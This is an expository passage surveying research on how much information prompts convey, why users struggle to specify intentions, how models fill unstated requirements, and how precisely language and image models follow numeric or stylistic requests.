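A user who picks one of K options conveys at most log₂ K bits. A choice between two options therefore reveals at most 1 bit, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states. Halving the typical error in 512 features would take at least 512 two-way choices or 256 four-way choices. Showing more pictures at once increases the information per choice only slowly, since a choice among sixteen conveys just twice as much as a choice among four.

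Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved a similar limit for a system that has to locate a user's ideal point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. After i two-way choices, the average squared error is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

This holds however the pairs are selected and the point is estimated. The bound falls to a quarter of its value every d choices, the same rate as in the normal case. After 20 choices, it is a sixteenth of its starting value in ten dimensions, but still about 95% of it in 512 dimensions.

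A choice between two options conveys a full bit only if both were equally likely beforehand and the user never picks the wrong one by mistake. With a 10% error rate, even a balanced choice conveys only 0.53 bits. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) found that well-chosen questions still reduce uncertainty by a steady amount per answer when the answers are noisy. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, learning preferences among K options from random pairs takes on the order of K² log K comparisons, but adapting each question to earlier answers can reduce this to K log K if the answers are reliable.

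Image compression shows roughly how many bits it takes to specify a real picture. In *Compressed Image Generation with Denoising Diffusion Codebook Models* (2025), a diffusion model adds one of K fixed noise vectors at each step instead of fresh random noise, so the list of choices determines the image exactly. To encode an existing picture, a program picks, at each step, the vector that best matches the difference between the target and the current estimate. In effect, the program steers the generator by choosing among K options, and it has the advantage of a target to compare against.

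*Turbo-DDCM* (2025) gives a figure of about 0.024 bits per pixel for this method on a 768×768 image, or roughly 14,000 bits in all. Turbo-DDCM combines several vectors at each step, which reduces the process to 30 steps in the set-up described in *Zero-shot diffusion image compression with sectioned codebooks and one channel code* (2026), where the latent space has 16,384 dimensions.

The table compares this cost with the most that some ordinary inputs could convey.

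| Message | Bits |
|---|---|
| One choice between two pictures | at most 1 |
| One choice among four pictures | at most 2 |
| Ten sliders with 100 distinguishable positions each | at most 66 |
| Twenty words, each chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 | at most 312 |
| Compressed description of one 768×768 picture | about 14,000 |

Twenty words could supply about 2% of the 14,000 bits in the compressed picture. A real prompt supplies less, because the words in a sentence are partly predictable from one another. But the compressed picture also records many details that Alice doesn't care about, so she needs to convey far fewer than 14,000 bits.

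### An error floor for prompts

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives a lower limit on error from the shortage of bits. In its model, a user with a particular task writes a prompt, the system interprets or rewrites it into an internal representation Z, and a solver answers using Z. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's ideal distribution of answers and the system's, which is zero only if they are identical.

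The theorem makes three assumptions. There are K equally likely tasks, which together make up a share α of everything users ask for. The tasks are different enough that no single way of responding can bring the average loss on any two of them below δ. And Z carries at most B bits about which of the K tasks the user has. The average loss over all requests is then at least

αδ [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]₊

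The subscript plus means that a negative value counts as zero. If we measure information in bits, log 2 is simply 1.

To see why, we can guess that the user's task is the one the system's response suits best. If the guess is wrong, the loss on the user's task must be at least δ, because it is no smaller than the loss on the guessed task and the two average at least δ. By Fano's inequality, any guess based on B bits is wrong with probability at least 1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K.

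The ratio (B + log 2)/log K compares the information that gets through, plus one bit, with the information needed to identify a task. With 1,024 equally likely tasks, identifying one takes 10 bits. If only 4 bits get through, the error probability is at least 1 − 5/10, or one half. A larger model or more training data cannot lower this limit. If these tasks make up a fifth of all requests, the average loss over all requests is at least 0.1δ.

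Some interfaces have a much higher error rate than the theorem's minimum. A menu with 16 buttons also conveys at most 4 bits, but each button has to stand for 64 tasks on average, so the system picks the wrong task at least 63 times in 64. The theorem's minimum is lower because it also covers other ways of conveying 4 bits on average, such as a message that indicates the right task half the time and a random wrong one otherwise.

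The floor disappears once B reaches log K − log 2, which is 9 bits in this example. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer implies failure, but it does not guarantee success.

B measures how much information about the task remains after the prompt is interpreted, not how long the prompt is. By the data processing inequality, a rewriter that sees only the prompt can reduce that information but cannot add to it. Mguni and colleagues also show that B is finite when users incur a penalty for departing from their usual prompts, but they do not estimate it for any real interface.

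The main illustration is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The true severity lies between 0 and 1, and a report of 7 covers the range from 0.6 to 0.7. The ideal treatment intensity follows a normal distribution centred on the true severity, with variance σ². Given only the report, the system can do no better than aim for the middle of the range. The true severity still varies within that range, with variance 0.1²/12. Dividing this by 2σ² gives an average loss of 1/(2400σ²), which more data cannot remove.

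This is a valid example of a floor, but it may be very low. The typical error is only about 3% of the scale. With σ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04, which would hardly matter. The loss rises to about 4.2 with σ = 0.01, where treatment has to match severity much more closely. Patients also don't have to use ten categories. They could write "6.4", although few people can judge their own pain that precisely. The paper suggests adding photographs and other evidence, but notes that the model must still compress these into a finite internal representation.

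### When the right answer is not allowed

Mguni and colleagues prove a separate lower bound on loss for systems that are forbidden to give certain answers. Suppose a medical assistant has to estimate the probability that a patient needs urgent care. The right estimate is 90%, but a safety policy caps the assistant's estimate at 60%. Even if the assistant understands the case perfectly, its loss is at least 0.23, the divergence between the right estimate and the nearest permitted one. If this happens in a fifth of cases, the average loss is at least 0.045.

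If the ideal answer is at least ε away from every permitted answer in a share β of cases, the average loss is at least βε. Adding detail to the prompt cannot reduce this lower bound if the permitted answers stay the same. If the producible set contains only permitted outputs, this loss is part of the producibility gap, whereas loss from too little information in the prompt is part of the steerability gap. When both lower bounds apply, the paper's combined bound is the larger of the two, not their sum.

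### How far the floor limits real users

A prompt may still be enough, because people often need far fewer bits than the size of the latent space suggests, partly thanks to shared knowledge. In *Towards improved lossy image compression* (2018), one person described a picture in words while another, who could not see it, rebuilt it using public-domain images. The describer didn't have to explain what a giraffe looks like, because the other person already knew. According to *Toward Textual Transform Coding* (2023), human judges rated such reconstructions above WebP image files of similar size for most types of image. In a follow-up project, the describer wrote Python code that a computer ran to rebuild the picture, which cut the number of bits by another factor of ten without reducing the judges' satisfaction.

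Shared knowledge helps because likely intentions take fewer bits to convey. Suppose half of all users want the same one of 1,024 streets, and the rest are spread evenly over the others. The entropy falls from 10 bits to 6, but only the users who want the popular street benefit. They now need 1 bit, while everyone else, including Alice, needs 11, one more than before. The theorem still applies to the other 1,023 streets, with α equal to one half.

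Users are also indifferent to many details. If 1,024 pictures fall into 64 groups of 16, and users don't care which picture they get within a group, there are only 64 tasks, because the theorem counts only tasks that need different responses. Specifying one takes 6 bits, and if 4 bits get through, the minimum error probability falls from one half to one sixth. This indifference is probably the main reason short prompts work as well as they do. But Alice must also convey which details she cares about, unless they are the same ones most people care about.

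Further turns can convey more bits. Three prompts that each add 3 new bits about the task convey 9 in total, just enough to remove the floor for 1,024 tasks. Mguni and colleagues recommend interaction and feedback, and Song and colleagues describe multi-turn prompting as a way to reduce misunderstanding. The data processing inequality still holds, with P now standing for all the user's messages together. Showing Alice a picture gives the system no information about her street until she responds, and her response helps only if it adds something new that the model can use. Many of the extra turns in the copying experiment evidently achieved little.

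A prompt can carry any amount of information if it is long enough. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt contains a program, which the transformer executes step by step, outputting intermediate results. The proof uses a specially constructed network with exact arithmetic, so it does not show that any existing model can do this. The prompt must also still contain all the information in the program, so a longer program needs a longer prompt.

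This weakens the claim by Mguni and colleagues that language itself is the bottleneck, though it does not contradict the floor, which depends on B being small. At nearly 16 bits per word, 14,000 bits would fit into about 900 freely chosen words. Ordinary prose would take several times as many, but current models can accept prompts of that length. In practice, the limit is more likely to be what people know how to write and what the model does with it.

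The seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so its raw capacity is 32 bits, as much as 32 perfect two-way choices. But its useful capacity is zero for a user who doesn't know which seed gives which picture, because that user can't choose a seed to match an intention.

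## Why is it hard to put an intention into a prompt?

Most people put far less information into a prompt than it can hold. To explain why, researchers in human-computer interaction start from a model that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman developed in the 1980s. In this model, a person using a machine sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions, carries them out, perceives what the system did, interprets it and compares it with the goal. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out which actions will achieve the goal, as when a writer can't find the button for bold text. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what the system has done and whether that meets the goal, as when she presses the button and can't tell whether anything has changed.

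Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that designers have mostly taken for granted that users will form an intention. The bold button in a word processor works the same way whatever the writer's reasons for pressing it. With a language model, the user types the intention itself, and most of the effort goes into deciding what to ask for. Subramonyam and colleagues call this problem the gulf of envisioning, which is the difficulty of forming an intention and putting it into a prompt without knowing what the model can do or how it will respond.

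### From a calculator to a chat box

Their framework compares systems along three dimensions. Functional flexibility is the range of tasks a system can do, intent specificity is how much detail the user's request contains, and output determinacy is how much the input determines the output. A calculator does a few tasks, needs an exact input and gives one answer. ChatGPT can attempt almost any writing task, accepts requests at any level of detail and can respond to the same request in many ways.

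A chat box doesn't show users what the model can do or when a request is incomplete, whereas a calculator's buttons show its functions and an incomplete sum gives no result. "Write a toast for Taylor" produces a toast, and so does a request for a heartwarming five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course, so the user gets no sign that the short request left anything out.

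Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps:

- The capability gap is the user's difficulty in working out how the model should do the task. Someone cutting a two-page text to one page decides along the way which points matter and which nuances to keep. Someone who hands the job to a model has to foresee those choices. Familiar tasks can be just as hard to specify. It is difficult to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, because the making reminds people of the steps.
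- The instruction gap is the difficulty of wording an intention so that the model responds as the user meant. For Taylor's toast, the user might write "make it funny" or "make it heartfelt", or tell the model to act as the event's host or as a best friend. Slight changes in wording can produce very different toasts, and the user can't tell in advance which wording will work.
- The intentionality gap opens when the user has skipped the planning. Someone who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" receives a finished speech without having thought about what a good one would contain, and so has little to judge it by. The speech may be perfectly clear, which is why this differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation.

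Trying again only partly helps, because people tend to fixate on the first solution they see. A user may keep editing a mediocre toast instead of asking for a different one.

The framework draws on cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, but it doesn't include an experiment that measures the gaps. Its capability gap covers two separate problems, not knowing what the model can do and not being able to spell out a procedure. A more useful way to sort the evidence is to ask whether users don't yet know their goal, lack the words for it, don't know what the model can do, or can't judge the result.

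### Not knowing the goal yet

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a language model that searches the literature and writes a long report. They selected the conversations in which the researcher reworded the question after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 questions, 45% added limits on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% added technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer.

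Wen and colleagues excluded questions that nobody reworded, so the 176 cases don't measure how often people leave things out. The logs also can't show whether a researcher had the period in mind from the start or only realized it mattered after reading a report about the wrong decade.

The same uncertainty affects evidence from image generation. *Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, cites a dataset in which Midjourney users wrote longer and more complex prompts as their sessions went on. It attributes this to users first relying on the model to infer what they mean and then spelling it out, for example by changing "dogs" to "Dalmatians". But someone might also discover that they wanted Dalmatians only after seeing a picture of retrievers.

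Subramonyam and colleagues describe an older study of artists that offers more direct evidence that goals develop during the work. Artists who handled and rearranged the objects before drawing a still life produced work that experts judged more original. Those artists may simply have been better, but the result fits the idea that people explore before they know what to make. A user who starts with a finished picture skips that exploration.

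### Knowing the goal but lacking the words

*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) compared three ways of asking for changes to a picture: text, drawing on the picture, and both together. Participants rated text alone as the worst way to express most kinds of change, especially changes to the size and relative position of objects. They rated the combination highest overall. These ratings measure how well people felt they could express themselves, so they are directly relevant to the difficulty of putting an intention into words, but they don't show whether the pictures came out right.

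Beginners who prompt a model for code seem to be held back more by missing information than by weak vocabulary. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginners, who had trouble describing what they wanted, judging the code they got and editing their prompts. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students struggle because they lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realize how much information a model needs. The study changed the technical terms in students' prompts to see if the code changed, and traced how students edited their prompts between attempts. Weak vocabulary was correlated with failure but did not explain it. The information in the prompt predicted success, and students who were stuck often made only trivial edits.

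Wen and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their agents' reports became significantly worse on most benchmarks when the researchers replaced technical terms in the questions with generic ones, such as "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". But that change also removes information, since many pain relievers are not NSAIDs. A student who calls a string "a bunch of letters" may still have described only one possible program. Both results make sense if a technical term matters mainly when it rules out things that the everyday word includes.

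### Not knowing what the model can do

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, an early study of this problem, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people with no expertise in prompting try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically, and drew general conclusions from too few conversations. They also expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would. Ten people are too few to estimate how common these habits are, and later models follow instructions much better, so the study is now better evidence about users' habits than about what models can do.

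People who write prompts for a living misjudge models too. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some of the requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and models already met 65% of those at least 98% of the time when the prompt didn't mention them. The developers had therefore often asked for things they would have got anyway.

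Training people to prompt may help a little. Tran (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, found that a 45-minute lesson probably made learners modestly better at specifying a goal for a program.

### Not being able to judge the result

Most people who know what they want can quickly tell whether a picture matches it. Code and research reports are harder to check, and users may not be able to tell from reading them that the prompt left something out.

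*AM-Bench* (2026) tested how AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, handle incomplete or vague instructions. When the goal was missing or vague, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were missing or vague, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that drop was inevitable, because an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it never received. So when users leave out a constraint, the agent usually finishes the task but breaks the constraint.

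*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why such omissions are hard to catch. The wording of an ambiguous request supports several readings, whereas an underspecified request, in the paper's narrower sense, states a clear problem but lacks facts needed to solve it. Users rarely know which facts the model lacks, and the model can silently assume values for them and answer confidently.

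Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in research reports when they removed details from questions in three benchmarks and graded the resulting reports against the complete questions. The reports covered less of what the full questions required, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reader could therefore check every reference without noticing that the report answered a somewhat different question.

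### What models do with the unsaid part

People normally leave things out in conversation, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes, and listeners often fill the gaps correctly. Yang and colleagues measured how often models fill them correctly. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%.

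These guesses are also unstable. When developers switch to a new version of a model, performance on a requirement sometimes drops by more than 20%, and such drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Models also meet requirements less reliably when a prompt states many at once. GPT-4o met 85% of requirements when a prompt listed 19 of them, while models met nearly 99% when each was stated alone. Yang and colleagues generated their prompts for the experiment and did not study developers at work, so the size of these effects in real products is uncertain.

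*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people had posted with photographs on Korean websites. One person asked whether there were more dragons besides "those 3", without naming the game. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 653 such questions to state the missing context, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search, GPT-5 scored only about 55.6% on the original questions, probably because a search helps little until the model has worked out what the question is about.

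Users probably couldn't achieve gains this large by writing more carefully. The rewriting model described what was in the photographs, so it had already done some of the visual recognition that the questions were meant to test. For example, someone who posts a photograph to find out what a creature is can't supply its name.

Wen and colleagues tested whether three deep research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, notice when something is missing from a prompt. Most often, the agents answered without any sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on terms that did not appear in the question, the earlier searches or the documents, which suggests that they filled the gap from their training. Reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons,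 perhaps because the agents noticed only the worst omissions.

### Specification, process and evaluation

In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) connect these design problems with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They divide the user's side of the task into three parts and illustrate them with the request "Write a TODO app".

Specification alignment means agreeing on what to produce. An assistant asked for an app might reply that it will write it in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items, which gives the user a chance to object. It can also correct the user's expectations, for instance by warning that it can't write in a certain programming language. Process alignment means agreeing on how to produce the app, such as which code libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand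 the result, perhaps by running the app in a safe test environment.

Specification corresponds roughly to Norman's gulf of execution, and evaluation to his gulf of evaluation. Process belongs to both, since a user may want to control the steps and may need to see them to trust the result. Terry and colleagues found that Midjourney supports specification more than process or evaluation. One command writes four prompts describing a picture the user uploads, and another shows which words in a prompt had the most influence. Both can teach users wording that works. A "chaos" setting gives some control over the process by varying the outputs, but the user can't predict what a given value will do.

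Alignment researchers face versions of these problems. They call the difficulty of stating a goal completely and correctly the specification problem, and they worry about intervening in a running system. They also look for ways to help people judge work too complex for them, for example by training other models to assess parts of it. Terry and colleagues argue that such methods could help ordinary users check outputs too. *SPEAR* (2026) applies the same three-part split to AI agents and treats alignment as something people and agents must maintain and repair as they work.

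Terry and colleagues also suggest that it may be impossible to close these gaps completely for very advanced systems. A very general model may have more abilities than anyone can list, people may still not understand how it works, and it may produce output that no one can check. The first problem is the least worrying for a particular user. Alice only needs to know whether an image generator can draw her street, not everything else it can do. The problem of checking output is harder to avoid, because someone who can't assess an answer gains little from knowing exactly what they asked for.

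### Will better models infer the rest?

Some evidence suggests that the gulf of envisioning might close without any effort from users if models keep getting better at guessing what people mean. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, against about 37% for Llama 3.3 70B. When Choi and colleagues made the questions explicit, GPT-5 gained less than half as much as GPT-5 Nano, which suggests that GPT-5 had already inferred more of the context. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and may guess more.

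Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument in their review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They say that further training on instructions and human preferences can help models interpret underspecified prompts, and they describe work on giving models more context about the user. But they conclude that the problems of human-centred design cannot be solved "by better models alone, nor by better interfaces alone", which is a judgement drawn from the literature rather than a measured result.

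The review's case study supports this claim. A team building an AI exercise coach interviewed health experts, who described staying "in the passenger seat" and helping clients work out their own goals and obstacles. Without those interviews, the team could have assumed that users wanted advice and that the model's main task was to make it accurate. A model with more knowledge of exercise would give better advice, but it couldn't infer a goal that the client had not yet formed.

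Models are best at inferring what most people want, which is probably why they guess format much more often than special circumstances. By the data processing inequality, they still can't infer details that nothing in the prompt hints at, such as the dip in the kerb at Alice's corner.

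## Does a model comply when the request is exact?

Models have to guess only when a request leaves something out. If Alice asks for twelve windows, or a writer asks for an answer of exactly eight words, the request states the number, and any mismatch comes from the model. The copying experiments gave only indirect evidence of this part of the gap, through prompts that matched the goal more closely than the resulting images did. Numerical requests allow a more direct test, because a program can compare the number requested with the number in the output.

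### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, borrow their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system to a desired state. They treat a conversation as a control process. It starts from an initial state x₀, the text that opens the conversation. At each turn the user supplies an input u, such as a prompt, and the model's reply becomes the new state x. A measuring function h turns the reply into a value y, such as its length or a formality score:

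x_t = φ(x₀, …, x_{t−1}; u₀, …, u_{t−1}),  y_t = h(x_t)

Here φ stands for the model. The method treats it as a black box.

Here the reachable set consists of values of y, and it can depend on how the conversation opens. Suppose the user may ask for a string of 1 to 10 characters. If the model produces only strings of 2, 3, 5 or 8 characters after the opening "Hi", whatever length the user asks for, then the reachable set for "Hi" is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

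A value is controllable if the model can reach it from every opening. A looser version requires the model to reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of them. Cheng and colleagues give an example with four openings: "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" and an empty one. If the model can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, those lengths form the controllable set for α = 0.25, even if a different opening fails for each length.

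Neither property guarantees that users get the value they ask for. A model that answered every request with a string of random length could reach all ten lengths from any opening, but it would be useless to someone who wanted 3 characters. Such a model lacks calibration, a close match between the amount requested and the amount in the output. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration with the mean absolute error and two correlations, one for whether larger requests give larger outputs and one for whether the relationship is linear.

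### How many conversations are enough

Nobody can try every input, so the method relies on sampling. It divides the range of y into N bins and draws m requests at random. If a bin comes up with probability at least p on each try, the chance that all m tries miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, we need

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

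With N = 10 and δ = p = 0.05, the second term is log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3. So 104 conversations are enough, with 95% confidence, to find every bin that comes up at least 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Google's Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough.

Estimating controllability also requires a sample of k openings, where k is at least log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α). Here ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes, and δ_C is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. All k reachable sets must be right at once, so each needs a much stricter confidence level than 95%. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and the other tolerances at 0.05, 59 openings with 214 samples each would be enough, for a total of about 12,600 conversations.

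The guarantee applies to any model, provided that y has an upper and a lower limit, but only for the requests, openings and measuring function used in the test. A differently worded prompt might produce a value that no tested prompt did, and a value that the test misses may still appear in a few per cent of conversations.

The estimate of the controllable set is also flawed because it keeps only the values that appear in all k reachable sets, so a single bad opening eliminates a value. In the string example, none of the four lengths would remain if the sample included all four openings, although all of them satisfy the definition. A value that the model can reach from exactly 90% of openings would remain after 59 random openings only about 0.2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' own example contradicts their statement that the estimate cannot leave out a controllable value. Their findings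 that a model is fully controllable are therefore more trustworthy than their findings that it isn't.

### Asking for a formality score

The main experiment asked three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story at a specific level of formality between 0 and 100%. Another neural network scored the story's formality. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the target, the score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This went on for up to five turns.

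Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable by the fifth turn, and all leaned towards formal text. When the first prompt included five sentences labelled with their formality, Qwen3 and Gemma3 could reach the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still could not. Qwen3 was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. One turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3 and Gemma3, while feedback helped SmolLM3 more.

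Feedback often made the models overshoot the target. It worked in one sample conversation with a target of 25.65%. Qwen3 first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. With a target of 96.31%, it wrote a sentence about proceeding to a designated location "at once", changed this to "immediately" and "without delay", and then went back to "at once". The score never fell below 99.6%. That was within the experiment's tolerance of ten points, and few readers would notice the difference, but the model clearly could not use the number.

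Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples. Larger models were more controllable and better calibrated, although calibration improved little beyond 4 to 8 billion parameters. The largest still had a mean error of about 0.25. The paper compares this with one third, the error of a model that produces random formality levels, but a model that always wrote at 50% formality would also have a mean error of 0.25. Unlike such a model, the 14-billion-parameter model tended to write more formally when more formality was requested.

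Success at one task did not predict success at another. With examples, Gemma3 could reach 61% of the range for average word length, while Qwen3 could reach only 7% and often produced stock sentences about a quick brown fox. Yet Qwen3, unlike Gemma3, was perfect at producing an odd or even number on request. SmolLM3 usually succeeded at this too, but it did not count as controllable because its success depended on how the conversation had started.

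### Objects, positions and colour

The prompts for image generators asked for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, and a detection program counted the objects drawn. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 across 80 kinds of object. Always drawing ten would give a mean error of 5.24, so the model used the number in the prompt. The correlation between the number requested and the number drawn was above 0.9, but this is weak evidence of accuracy on large numbers. A model that drew the exact number up to ten, and ten for every larger request, would also have a correlation of about 0.9.

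The models had more trouble with position than with number. When asked to put an object in one of the four corners or the centre, they tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could put the object in any of the five positions, but often didn't put it in the one the prompt specified.

FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. By the paper's own definition, both models are controllable here but lack calibration, although its main text calls saturation "not controllable". Alice couldn't set the saturation of her picture with such a model, but she could generate many pictures and keep one that looked right.

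### The wrong amount and the wrong attribute

A model can hit the requested value and still spoil something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), therefore scores several attributes of a text at once, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The original text is a point z₀ in the space of these attributes, the user's goal is another point z*, and the model's rewrite lands at ẑ. The steering error is the distance from z* to ẑ. It has one part along the line from z₀ to z* and one part at right angles to that line:

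miscalibration = (error along the line) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (error at right angles to the line) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4), but the model's rewrite scores (0.6, 0.7). The steering error is the distance between the two, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved about 0.42 and ended 0.3 away from the line between its starting point and the goal, so side effects are 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. A model that returned the text unchanged would have no side effects but a miscalibration of 1.

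The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each and four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each request named three attributes to change. These requests were less exact than those in GenCtrl because the prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues grouped goals and results into matching ranges before scoring, so that models weren't penalized for missing exact numbers that the prompts didn't include.

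Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random attribute levels. Its median score for side effects was 0.718, about the same as in the example above. Larger models generally came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects barely improved with size, and the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families showed the same pattern.

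### Prompting, selecting and training

Better prompts mainly helped the model come closer to the requested amount of change. When the researchers gave Llama3.1-8B specific editing instructions and dropped an order to leave everything else alone, its median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed high with every prompt they tried.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study achieved with a single attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. So the model could produce better rewrites, but it rarely did. Each further doubling, up to 128 attempts, reduced the error by at most 0.031. As in the blind rewriting experiment, the selection relied on knowing the goal.

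Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. They trained the same model on requests to change reading difficulty or formality, one at a time. The table gives mean scores on texts not used in training.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
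| Best of 128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60% but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model had an advantage on side effects because it returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which no longer happened after training. The reward has to include both kinds of error because training on either one alone made the other worse, as the last two rows show.

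### Attributes that usually go together

Difficult texts tend to be formal, so a model trained on ordinary writing might have trouble changing difficulty without changing formality. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama3.3-70B to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, the texts also became more formal. The model's median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions.

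If nobody could write the text in question, the loss would belong to the producibility gap. But the formulas leave room for unusual combinations. The study measured reading difficulty by the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Short sentences full of nouns can therefore be both formal and easy to read. The trained model used this solution for one text. It chose longer words, which raised the reading grade by about 3.5, but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the grade by 3.9. Chang and colleagues assumed that all their goals were feasible in this way, without checking each one.

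They also report that training made the two attributes more independent, because the difference in side effects between the two kinds of request shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. That reading is generous, because the difference shrank mainly as side effects on the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on requests in opposite directions hardly changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

Even attributes that seem unrelated can interfere with each other, though the effect varies with the model and the pair of attributes. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for levels from 0 to 4 of attributes such as humour, clarity and politeness. A stronger model ranked the results, and the researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and the requested levels. For clarity in stories by Gemma 3 12B, the correlation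 fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the prompt also asked for a random level of politeness. For Qwen3-14B, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.64. Formality and assertiveness barely affected each other in Gemma's stories, and both correlations stayed at 0.89 or higher.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are small, and even GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked short factual questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", the eleven models in the main analysis complied 49.5% of the time. Their answers were off by 0.71 words on average, so they often missed narrowly.

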